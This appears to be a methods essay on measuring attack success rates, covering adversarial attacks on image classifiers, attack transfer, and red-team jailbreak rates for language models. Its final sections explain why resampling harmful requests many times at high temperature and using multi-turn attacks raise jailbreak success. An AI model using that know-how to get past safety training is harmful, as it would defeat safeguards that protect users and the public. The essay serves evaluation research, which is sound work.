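| Dataset | Classes | Budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Approximate ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
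| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 52% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 36% |

ASR is slightly lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has 100 times as many classes, probably in large part because its budget is half as large. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and budget, and ASR is 13 points higher on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The models also differ between these rows, so the number of classes may not explain the whole gap.

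More classes usually raise the ASR. If an attack makes a classifier mistake one breed of dog for another, it succeeds on a dataset that labels breeds but fails on one that labels them all "dog", even though the network, the image and the perturbation could be the same.

Attack success also depends on the distance between classes. Suppose a classifier assigns each image to the nearer of two class averages a distance D apart. An image at one of the averages is D/2 from the boundary, so an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 can change its label if D is 2 but not if D is 4.

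Clean accuracy also affects the ASR, as the choice of denominator showed for two models on one test set, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by different amounts on different datasets. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture and found that, in the ℓ∞ tasks, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

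### Curves, several attacks and matched accuracy

Two earlier benchmarks disagreed over whether transformers are more robust than CNNs, and Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different perturbation budgets. They recommend using a binary search to find the smallest adversarial perturbation for each image, then plotting accuracy against the budget ε instead of reporting it at a single value. Such a curve would show DeiT-S ahead of ResNet-50 at ε = 0.001 and level with it at 4/255.

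Curves rank two models only if one stays above the other over the budgets that matter. The binary search also assumes that an attack that works at one budget works at every larger one. A perfect attack would, but a real one can fail at a larger budget, and the search then continues in the wrong range. The horizontal axis is ε in a single norm, so plotting two datasets together does not make their budgets comparable.

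The minimum perturbation for each image partly avoids this problem. Dividing it by the distance to the nearest image of another class would adjust it for the dataset. The distortion curves for autoencoders use a similar ratio, but the order of the datasets still changed with the attack. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how different two images look, since shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change most of its values. A median also hides the most fragile images. Two models can both have a median of 4/255 while one fails on a third of its images at 1/255.

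Using several attack types would have exposed the reversal in the Patch-Fool results. Each attack needs to be generated separately for each model, because perturbations built on a CNN often fail on a transformer. But pooling the results into one success rate would mix threat models, and no value of ε naturally corresponds to an unlimited change to one patch. If someone might put a sticker on a road sign, patch attacks deserve more weight than invisible noise.

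No set of attacks covers every way a model can be wrong. Reznik and colleagues searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two of their four models would confidently label differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of choices. The average had to be near 50%, because one of the two models agreed with whichever label a person chose. But the design didn't prevent one model from agreeing with people more often than the others, and none clearly did, even though their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. The majority answer of the other participants matched people's choices at least 85% of the time.

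Matching models on clean accuracy removes one cause of misleading success rates. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that, across 18 ImageNet models, the perturbation size needed to fool a model was linear in the logarithm of its classification error, and more accurate models could generally be fooled with smaller perturbations. But among the adversarially trained models that Reznik and colleagues list, the more accurate ones are also more robust. A correction for accuracy fitted to one group would therefore fail on the other.

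Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, RobustART, because its uniform training settings left its models well short of the best available. Uniform training helps isolate the effect of architecture, but someone choosing a model to deploy needs to compare the best version of each architecture.

### Counting the perturbations that work

Robust accuracy treats an image with one adversarial perturbation the same as an image with billions. Olivier and Raj propose adversarial sparsity to tell them apart. (It has nothing to do with sparse codes or sparse features. It describes how rare the successful perturbations are.)

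For an ℓ2 budget, the tester draws a random direction and looks for the smallest angle from it at which a perturbation of length ε fools the model. PGD searches within a cone around the direction, and a binary search finds the narrowest cone in which PGD succeeds. The score is the average angle over 100 directions, so a larger score means that successful perturbations are harder to find.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the tester randomly changes each value in the image by +ε or −ε, puts the values in a random order, and lets the attacker reset the changes to the first m. The score is the average of the smallest m for which the attack succeeds. Olivier and Raj compute both scores only on images where the attack can succeed.

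They tested two adversarially trained networks of the same design, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR | Adversarial sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with extra data (Gowal and others, 2020) | 94.74% | 80.5% | 15.0% | 0.590 (34°) |
| Trained without extra data (Rebuffi and others, 2021) | 92.41% | 80.4% | 13.0% | 0.545 (31°) |

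Robust accuracy does not distinguish the two networks. The second has a slightly lower ASR, but on the images where the attack can succeed, successful perturbations are harder to find for the first. Sampling only 100 directions adds an error of about 0.002, which is much smaller than this difference.

The measure can also distinguish between models that both fail completely. An ordinary ResNet-18 and one trained with RICAP, a form of data augmentation, both have 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. On average, an attacker must control 57 of the 3,072 values to break the ordinary model and 105 to break the RICAP model. An attacker who controls all of them breaks both, so the difference matters only for an attacker with less control or a weaker search.

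Olivier and Raj also used the measure to test the claim that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. A ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had 0% robust accuracy and an ℓ2 sparsity of 0.183, compared with 0.180 for the ordinary ResNet-18. They take this as evidence against the claim, although the comparison covers only one transformer and one norm.

The sparsity score is biased when the models being compared differ in robust accuracy. If better training protects the images that already had few adversarial perturbations, those images drop out of the average, and the average falls. Olivier and Raj suggest this is why models with higher robust accuracy often had lower sparsity under ℓ∞ attacks. The score is therefore easiest to interpret for models with similar robust accuracy, like the two WideResNets.

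The ℓ∞ score also reflects the number of successful perturbations only indirectly. Olivier and Raj show that it falls roughly in step as the logarithm of that number rises if the successful perturbations are scattered at random, but they may not be. Suppose a perturbation succeeds whenever it raises one particular value, which half of all perturbations do. Half of the random starting points then succeed at once. From the other half, the attacker has to go through the values in random order until that one comes up, which takes about 1,536 values on average. The score is then about 768, far above the 202 to 277 of the adversarially trained networks, even though half of all perturbations succeed.

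Finally, the score is reliable only if PGD finds a successful perturbation whenever the cone or the set of free values contains one. If masked gradients stall the search, the score is too high. Olivier and Raj adapted their attack to get gradients through preprocessing defences such as JPEG compression, and found that compression raised the ℓ∞ score from 56.8 to 80.9 but lowered the ℓ2 score from 0.180 to 0.161. They interpret the higher ℓ∞ score as partial protection that robust accuracy does not capture. The increase could also mean that the adapted gradients were still imperfect, and a gradient-free search would help distinguish between these explanations.

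## Attacks carried from one model to another

The success rate of a transfer attack depends on both the source model, on which the attacker builds the perturbation, and the target model, which receives it. Researchers arrange these rates in a transfer matrix, with one row per source and one column per target. The diagonal holds the white-box results, where the source and target are the same model.

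*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports such rates for detectors of manipulated images. An attack succeeds if the target classifies a manipulated image as authentic, and the denominator includes only images the target detected before the attack.

Attack success rate can make a defended model look worse than an undefended one if it is calculated over all adversarial images, including those whose originals the model already misclassified. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calculates it this way in a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks. A simple iterative attack built on ResNet-50 had a success rate of 7.5% on an undefended ViT and 39.7% on an adversarially trained classifier. GRA, a much stronger transfer attack, raised the ViT's rate to 46.3% but the other classifier's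 only to 49.7%. Most of the 39.7% probably consists of images that the adversarially trained classifier got wrong before the attack.

### Reading a low value

A low value off the diagonal can mean that the target is robust, that the attack from this source is weak, or that the two models are too dissimilar for the attack to transfer. The rest of the matrix helps distinguish these cases. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the matrix below in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They ran ten steps of PGD on four adversarially trained classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, using 500 images that all the models classified correctly.

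| Source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

Attacks on ConvNeXt-B have low success rates whichever model they were made on, including ConvNeXt-B itself, so it is probably the most robust of the four targets. To adjust for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate. The adjusted rates are 10% to 15% for ConvNeXt-B and 21% to 23% for ResNet-50. The adjustment reduces the gap between the two models' averages from a factor of four to less than a factor of two.

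Dividing an attack's transfer rate by its white-box rate on the target model can mislead when the white-box attack is weak. OPS, an attack designed to transfer, succeeds on 8.2% of images when carried from Swin-B to ResNet-50, about the same as PGD's 7.0%. But when built on ResNet-50 itself, OPS succeeds on only 13.4%, compared with 32.2% for PGD. The adjusted rates are 61% for OPS and 22% for PGD, mostly because OPS is the weaker white-box attack. The denominator should be the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack available on the target.

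When attacks are built on only one source model, it is easy to mistake a weak source for robust targets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also attacked ordinary versions of ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B with a budget of 16/255. PGD attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled these models on an average of 6.2% of images, compared with 78.3% for attacks built on an adversarially trained Swin-B.

A high success rate on the source model doesn't guarantee good transfer either. PGD had succeeded against the ordinary ResNet-50 on every image. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, single-step FGSM succeeds on 49.2% of images against the source model and the iterative attack on 99.6%, yet FGSM transfers better to all seven other undefended models. The extra steps seem to fit the perturbation to details specific to the source.

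Two models with the same architecture can still differ enough to affect how well attacks transfer between them. PGD attacks carried from a robust ResNet-50 to an ordinary one succeeded on 5.6% of images, although the ordinary network has no resistance to a white-box attack. Attacks carried in the other direction succeeded on 0.4%.

### Two equally vulnerable targets

Suppose an adaptive attack has an 80% success rate against both target model A and target model B on the same test images. Source model 1 started from the same pretrained weights as A, and source model 2 started from the same pretrained weights as B.

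| Attack built on | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 80% | 80% |
| Source 1 | 70% | 10% |
| Source 2 | 12% | 68% |

A paper that used only source 1 would report B as seven times safer than A, but the gap arises because A resembles source 1. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate doesn't correct this, because both targets have the same white-box rate. The results from source 2 show that the difference depends on which source is paired with which target. The 10% rate is still useful to someone who deploys B and knows that attackers have access only to source 1, but deployers seldom know that.

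### Transfer in a task with known labels

It is hard to say which similarities between two image classifiers let an attack on one work on the other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, studies this question in networks small enough to analyse. The paper appeared at ICML 2026 as *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

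The input is a list of numbers in k equal groups, one group per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. Each number is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1. A two-layer network compresses the list into m hidden values and then computes one logit per class:

h = Wₑx,  z = W_d h

When m is smaller than k, the classes have to share dimensions, so they are in superposition.

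The first proposition gives the best perturbation for moving an input from class a to class b. Let w_c be the row of W_d that reads out class c. A perturbation δ changes the hidden values by Wₑδ, so it changes the lead of b over a by

(w_b − w_a)ᵀWₑδ = g·δ,  where g = Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖‖δ‖, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation of ℓ2 size ε is therefore εg/‖g‖. (With more than two classes, a third class may overtake both, so this perturbation doesn't always produce label b.)

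The entries of g show how much each input affects whether the model outputs class a or class b. Only the inputs of those two classes have any effect unless there is superposition, in which case the attack also changes inputs of unrelated classes whose directions overlap with those of a and b.

For example, two networks might each have four classes, with one input per class and two hidden values. In the first network, classes 1 to 4 point east, north, west and south. In the second, the directions of classes 3 and 4 are swapped. The best attack for changing the first network's prediction from class 1 to class 2 lowers inputs 1 and 4 and raises inputs 2 and 3, here by 0.1 each.

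| | Inputs 1 to 4 | First network's hidden values | Second network's hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | (0.7, 0.4), class 1 | (0.7, 0.4), class 1 |
| Attacked | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.0 | (0.5, 0.6), class 2 | (0.7, 0.4), class 1 |

The correct output is still class 1, because 0.7 is the largest input, but the first network now outputs class 2. The second network's hidden values haven't changed, because the effects of the four changes cancel. Yet it is just as vulnerable to an attack of the same size designed against it, which would lower input 3 and raise input 4 instead.

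A second proposition covers the opposite case, in which one network's directions are a rotated or mirrored copy of another's. The two networks then have the same overlaps and therefore the same g, so the best attack on one is also the best attack on the other.

Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks of each size and ran 1,000 PGD attacks on each to check whether real attacks follow the formula. They compared the successful perturbations with the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for networks with 6 classes and 2 hidden values, 0.96 for 30 and 10, and 0.92 for 90 and 30. Random perturbations averaged 0.00.

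The paper concludes that PGD exploits interference, but the match alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the lead of b over a is g whether or not the classes overlap. A control experiment provides more convincing evidence. When the network had as many hidden values as classes, it gave each class a direction at right angles to the rest, and 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples.

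### When the true class must stay the same

That zero depends on a stricter definition of success than the usual one. Stevinson and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer. In the control, the only way to change the network's answer was to make another group's sum the largest, which also changes the correct answer. An ordinary success rate would have counted those attempts as successes.

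The stricter rule can also make the measured success rate fall as the budget grows, because an attack that changes an input enough to change its correct class no longer counts. This may explain why, in an earlier version of the paper, networks with four classes and two hidden values had 88.1% robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 but 99.4% at ε = 0.5.

No formula gives the true class of a photograph, so researchers assume that a small enough perturbation doesn't change it. That is usually reasonable at 4/255 but less certain at 16/255, the usual budget in transfer studies. If a perturbation blurs the details that distinguish two dog breeds, several models may misclassify the image without sharing any particular weakness. Asking people to label a sample of the attacked images would partly check whether the true class has changed.

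### How shared geometry affects transfer

Networks trained from different random starting points can arrange the same classes differently. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar these arrangements were by changing the training data. In one condition, the features were independent. In another, each feature tended to occur with a partner from another class. In a third, the classes formed a circle, and neighbouring classes tended to be active together.

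Classes that often occur together interfere less if the network arranges them suitably, so stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements. In the ICML version, 5% of attacks transferred between independently trained networks with uncorrelated features, 33% with paired features and 98% with the circular pattern. The earlier version reported 18%, 32% and 94% for seven classes and two hidden values. There, the similarity between two networks' arrangements rose from 0.23 to 0.47 and 0.88. (This score correlates the two networks' tables of cosine similarities between classes, so rotating a network doesn't affect it.)

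Changing the correlations also changes the test data and can make the networks easier to attack. With six classes at ε = 0.1, robust accuracy was 75.4% on uncorrelated data and 45.6% on fully correlated data. Weaker targets could therefore account for some of the extra transfer. The results for four classes largely answer this objection:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | White-box ASR | Transfer |
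|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 100.0% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Fully correlated | 100.0% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 98.5% |

The two kinds of network are almost equally vulnerable, but attacks transfer ten times as often between the correlated ones. The transfer column must include only attacks that had already worked on the source, since a rate of 98.5% over all inputs would be far above the white-box rate. These transfer rates can't go into the same matrix as the rates for the four image classifiers, because those include every test image.

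Such patterns can arise without superposition. Stevinson and colleagues also trained networks to add two numbers modulo P, and the networks learned to represent each number as sines and cosines at a few frequencies. These features were at right angles, yet PGD still broke the networks by disturbing the frequencies. None of the attacks transferred to a network that had learned different frequencies.

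### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

In the experiment on real images, each classifier had a bottleneck of m values just before its final output. The ratio of m to the number of classes, k, ran from 0.2 to 1.0, so the bottlenecks for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, were 2, 3, 5 and 10 values. The classifiers were vision transformers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The paper's appendix lists a ResNet-50 for STL-10, which also has ten classes.

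Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the overlaps in the bottleneck predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the new one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with two values in the bottleneck and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 at the narrowest bottleneck to 0.34 at the widest. ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolution nor attention, showed the same trend. These overlaps seem to shape the attacks on these networks, particularly when the bottleneck is narrow.

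It does not seem to determine how often the attacks succeed. The table gives the results for transformers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with accuracy on corrupted images (blur, noise, weather effects) for comparison. The last column is calculated from the averages.

| m/k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 80.0% |
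| 0.3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 83.5% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 84.7% |
| 1.0 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 84.5% |

Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy on corrupted images falls along with clean accuracy as the bottleneck narrows, while accuracy under attack is low at every width. They take this as evidence that lost capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. But the table doesn't show that superposition in the bottleneck increases the vulnerability either. The ASR is slightly lower at the narrowest bottleneck, and it is 84.5% at the widest, where the classes can be represented without overlap. Most of the vulnerability probably arises in earlier layers.

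The earlier version of the paper, which used a bottleneck trained on top of a finished transformer, found the expected trend. At ε = 0.01, the ASR rose from 18.2% to 38.3% as the bottleneck narrowed from ten values to two. Transfer between networks from different random starts also rose. The ICML version reports no transfer rates for image models, so the evidence that a narrower bottleneck increases transfer comes only from the earlier experiments.

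Some of those earlier attacks were also weak because they took 100 steps of size 0.01, which can move an ℓ2 attack at most 1.0 from its starting point, while the budgets went up to 5.0. With ten values in the bottleneck, the network kept 42.7% of its clean accuracy at a budget of 5.0.

The similar arrangements may also depend on the classifier making mistakes. When the experiment started from a transformer pretrained on millions of images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the classes were about equally spaced in the bottleneck, in a different order each time. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the weaker classifiers arrived at similar arrangements because they confused the same pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs. If so, this explanation of transfer may not apply to highly accurate classifiers.

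### Choosing sources, attacks and inputs

A fair comparison needs several source models, because any one of them may resemble one of the targets. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types and found that earlier work, mostly on CNNs, had often overestimated transfer. The ranking of the attacks also changed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports complete transfer matrices for medical images, one for a set of three transformers and one for a set of four CNNs, but it doesn't test transfer between the two families. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses 18 sources and, after exclusions, 163 targets. It excludes the sources from the targets so that white-box results can't inflate the averages.

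Larger source models don't always produce attacks that transfer better. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), attacks from ResNet-18 succeeded more often than those from the much deeper ResNet-101 on several targets. For each target, the paper also reports the highest success rate across all sources except the target itself, because an attacker can choose the source. In the example with targets A and B, these highest rates are 70% and 68%. Counting an image as a success if an attack from any of the sources works on it would give an even tighter lower bound on the target's vulnerability.

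Even many sources don't replace an adaptive attack on each target. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warned that a defence can look robust merely because its weaknesses differ from those of the undefended model that supplied the attacks. Recent tests of purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it, show how large the error can be. Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured an ASR of 6.0% on DiffPure, a purifier based on a diffusion model, using attacks built on the undefended classifier. Attacks built through a simple averaging filter reached 7.4%, and attacks built through another diffusion purifier reached 63.6%. (All these pipelines share one classifier, which makes transfer easier than between unrelated systems.)

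A fair comparison also requires attacks to use comparable effort. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) compared more than 30 methods on this basis, and Wang, Ge and colleagues gave all their untargeted attacks the same budget and ten iterations. Some methods then failed to beat established baselines, which suggests that the original comparisons had favoured them. Equal iterations don't guarantee equal computation, though, because some attacks average the gradient over many altered copies of the image at each step. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* fixes the number of copies at 21 for every attack of this type.

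Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend testing only on images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. Their own purifier results don't seem to follow this rule. The averaging filter has a clean accuracy of 87.0% on the chosen images, so 13% count as successes without an attack. For DiffPure the figure is 4.8%, which accounts for most of its 6.0% and 7.4% success rates. A drawback of the rule is that each added model removes more of the difficult images, and the remaining ones may be harder to attack. Reporting how many images remain would let readers judge this effect.

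They also recommend a budget of 4/255 instead of 16/255, arguing that large perturbations can damage an image enough to fool unrelated models. At the smaller budget, the average transfer rate of OPS from an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. But a smaller budget weakens every attack, so the fall doesn't show how much of the 71.9% came from general damage. Perturbation size alone can't explain the 71.9%, because PGD with the same source and budget reached only 6.2%. Targeted attacks are a better check, since general damage is unlikely to produce one chosen label. At 16/255, OPS produced the chosen label on 11.7% of images.

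## Comparing language models by red-team success rates

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so its attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many times the attacker tries as well as on the judge. Even so, developers, buyers and security firms increasingly rank models by ASR after red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

### What the rate is an estimate of

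In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They start with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better also covers other patients, so it concerns underlying survival probabilities that the trial only estimates. Statisticians call these estimands.

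For a jailbreak, the simplest estimand is

α = Pr over x ~ D [ s(R(x), x) = 1 ], under conditions C

Here x is a harmful request, D is the distribution of requests the tester cares about, and R(x) is the model's answer when someone attacks it with that request. The success criterion s equals 1 if the answer is truly harmful and 0 otherwise. The conditions C cover everything else that affects the result, such as the attacker's knowledge, the model's settings and the number of attempts. Changing s, D or C changes the estimand, even if the model stays the same.

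Testers have no direct access to s or D, so they use a judge in place of s and a list of a few hundred requests in place of D. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions that together make a comparison sound. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. For example, comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another fails this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR measure its own estimand well.

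Running the same procedure on two models does not guarantee that their attack success rates are comparable. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the benchmark's own questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in both versions. An identical procedure is also not always necessary, since a fair test of toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French.

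### One attempt or the best of many

Suppose a request succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Two models can have the same ASR on a single attempt and very different ones after 100:

| | Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% of requests always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per request | 1% | 1% |
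| At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% | 1% |

The formula's curve flattens as p grows, so for a given average p, the rate after many attempts is highest when all requests are equally likely to succeed and lowest when each one either always or never does. A single-attempt ASR of 1% can therefore correspond to anything from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts. Both rates are valid, but the single-attempt rate describes an attacker who asks once, while the best-of-100 rate describes one who can keep asking and recognise a useful answer.

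Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition matters by putting 100 harmful requests to chat versions of Llama 2, an openly available model. They collected 49 answers to each request at each of 49 sampling settings, and later added two higher temperatures, which make word choice more random. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the single-attempt ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

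The averages did not show that success was distributed differently at higher temperatures. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but a larger number went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The model's results moved from something like the right-hand column of the table towards the left-hand one.

Published comparisons sometimes use success rates based on different numbers of attempts. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. Their method drew 392 answers per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got a single answer. With 392 attempts, a request that succeeds at least 1% of the time has at least a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, using the suffixes it produces while it runs.

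Repeating a plain request many times can also rival a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, counting a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The baseline, which sent each plain request only once, reached 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but allowing the baseline only one attempt made the jailbreaks look more effective than they were.

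### Requests that aren't harmful

The same 160 requests illustrate a failure of measurement validity. Chu and colleagues wrote them to break the usage policies of large AI companies, yet between 31% and 52% of the plain requests succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories, 80% to 94% did. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could answer without obviously doing anything wrong.

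Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten requests in the political category against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, would clearly not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. Several were only questions about whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material. The high ASR in this category (over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) is therefore weak evidence of how well those models follow the policy.

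Comparing categories is also risky. If the requests about crime are blunt and those about adult content are mild, the model will seem weaker on adult content whatever its real tendencies. The comparison would be meaningful if the requests in each category came from actual use of the system, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of harm occurs in practice.

### How judge errors change a ranking

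A judge makes two kinds of error. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. With one attempt per request, the expected ASR is

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Take a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%.

| True rate α | Expected ASR | Share of counted successes that are false |
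|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 85% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |

The same judge makes the safest model look almost six times as vulnerable as it is, but barely changes the result for the weakest. When few answers are harmful, nearly all of them are harmless answers that the judge can flag by mistake. The model with a true rate of 10% is ten times as vulnerable as the one with 1%, but its measured rate is only 2.3 times as high.

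The judge's errors don't change the expected ranking if its error rates are the same for every model and its TPR is higher than its FPR. If the error rates differ between models, the ranking can change. Suppose model A has a true ASR of 5% and model B 10%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers from both. If it also flags 10% of A's harmless answers and 2% of B's, the expected ASRs are 14.0% for A and 10.8% for B, so A looks less safe than B even though its true rate is lower.

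A judge can be equally accurate on two models with the same true rate and still give them different ASRs. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second.

They also cite a real reversal. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one jailbreak with a set of rules, it succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. At least one of these judges must have put the two models in the wrong order, unless they really are equally vulnerable. (Three judges had likewise disagreed about whether inserting a sparse autoencoder reduced jailbreaks at all.)

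Repeated attempts also increase false positives. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge flags a random 1% of its answers. After 100 attempts at each request, about 63% of requests would count as successful attacks. This casts some doubt on the 83% success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues measured for repeated plain requests. High temperatures produce more garbled text, and Huang and colleagues found that their judge flagged some answers with no content, although they filtered those out.

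Researchers disagree about how often judges err in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under five attacks. The judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the topic, and averaged only slightly better than chance. However, the human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. That leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the near-chance figure doesn't describe judges' accuracy over all answers. It does show that many counted successes are doubtful. The study corrects for this by multiplying each ASR by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. This can only lower an ASR, because it ignores harmful answers that the judge missed.

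*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) suggests that random judge errors have little effect on the ranking of models. In 1,000 simulations that flipped judge labels at random, based on observed rates of disagreement, the average rank correlation with the original was between 0.933 and 0.975. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias, which reversed the order of models A and B.

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

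α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the 5.85% in the table, this recovers the true value of 1%. When the ASR is low, though, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed FPR. If the tester believed the FPR was 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 2.2%, more than double the true value.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, choose estimands that support the intended claim, and check that answering each request would meet the success criterion. They also recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, and correcting for them where they differ. This last step is probably the most useful and the most laborious, since estimating a false positive rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 hand-labelled harmless answers per model. Testers also need to keep detailed records of every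 attempt, because these problems often can't be corrected afterwards.

### Fifteen models under two kinds of attack

In May 2026, the network and security company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a comparison of 15 proprietary models. Conley and Chang gave each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, where the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model, where the attacker can adapt to the model's replies. The table shows nine of the models.

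| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
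| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The two tests rank the models very differently. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Nova 2 Lite are level on single-turn prompts, but under multi-turn attack Grok comes last and Nova comes first. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 differ by about half a point on single-turn prompts, which could be due to chance, and by 13.5 points on multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn ASR does not reliably predict how well a model resists attack over a conversation.

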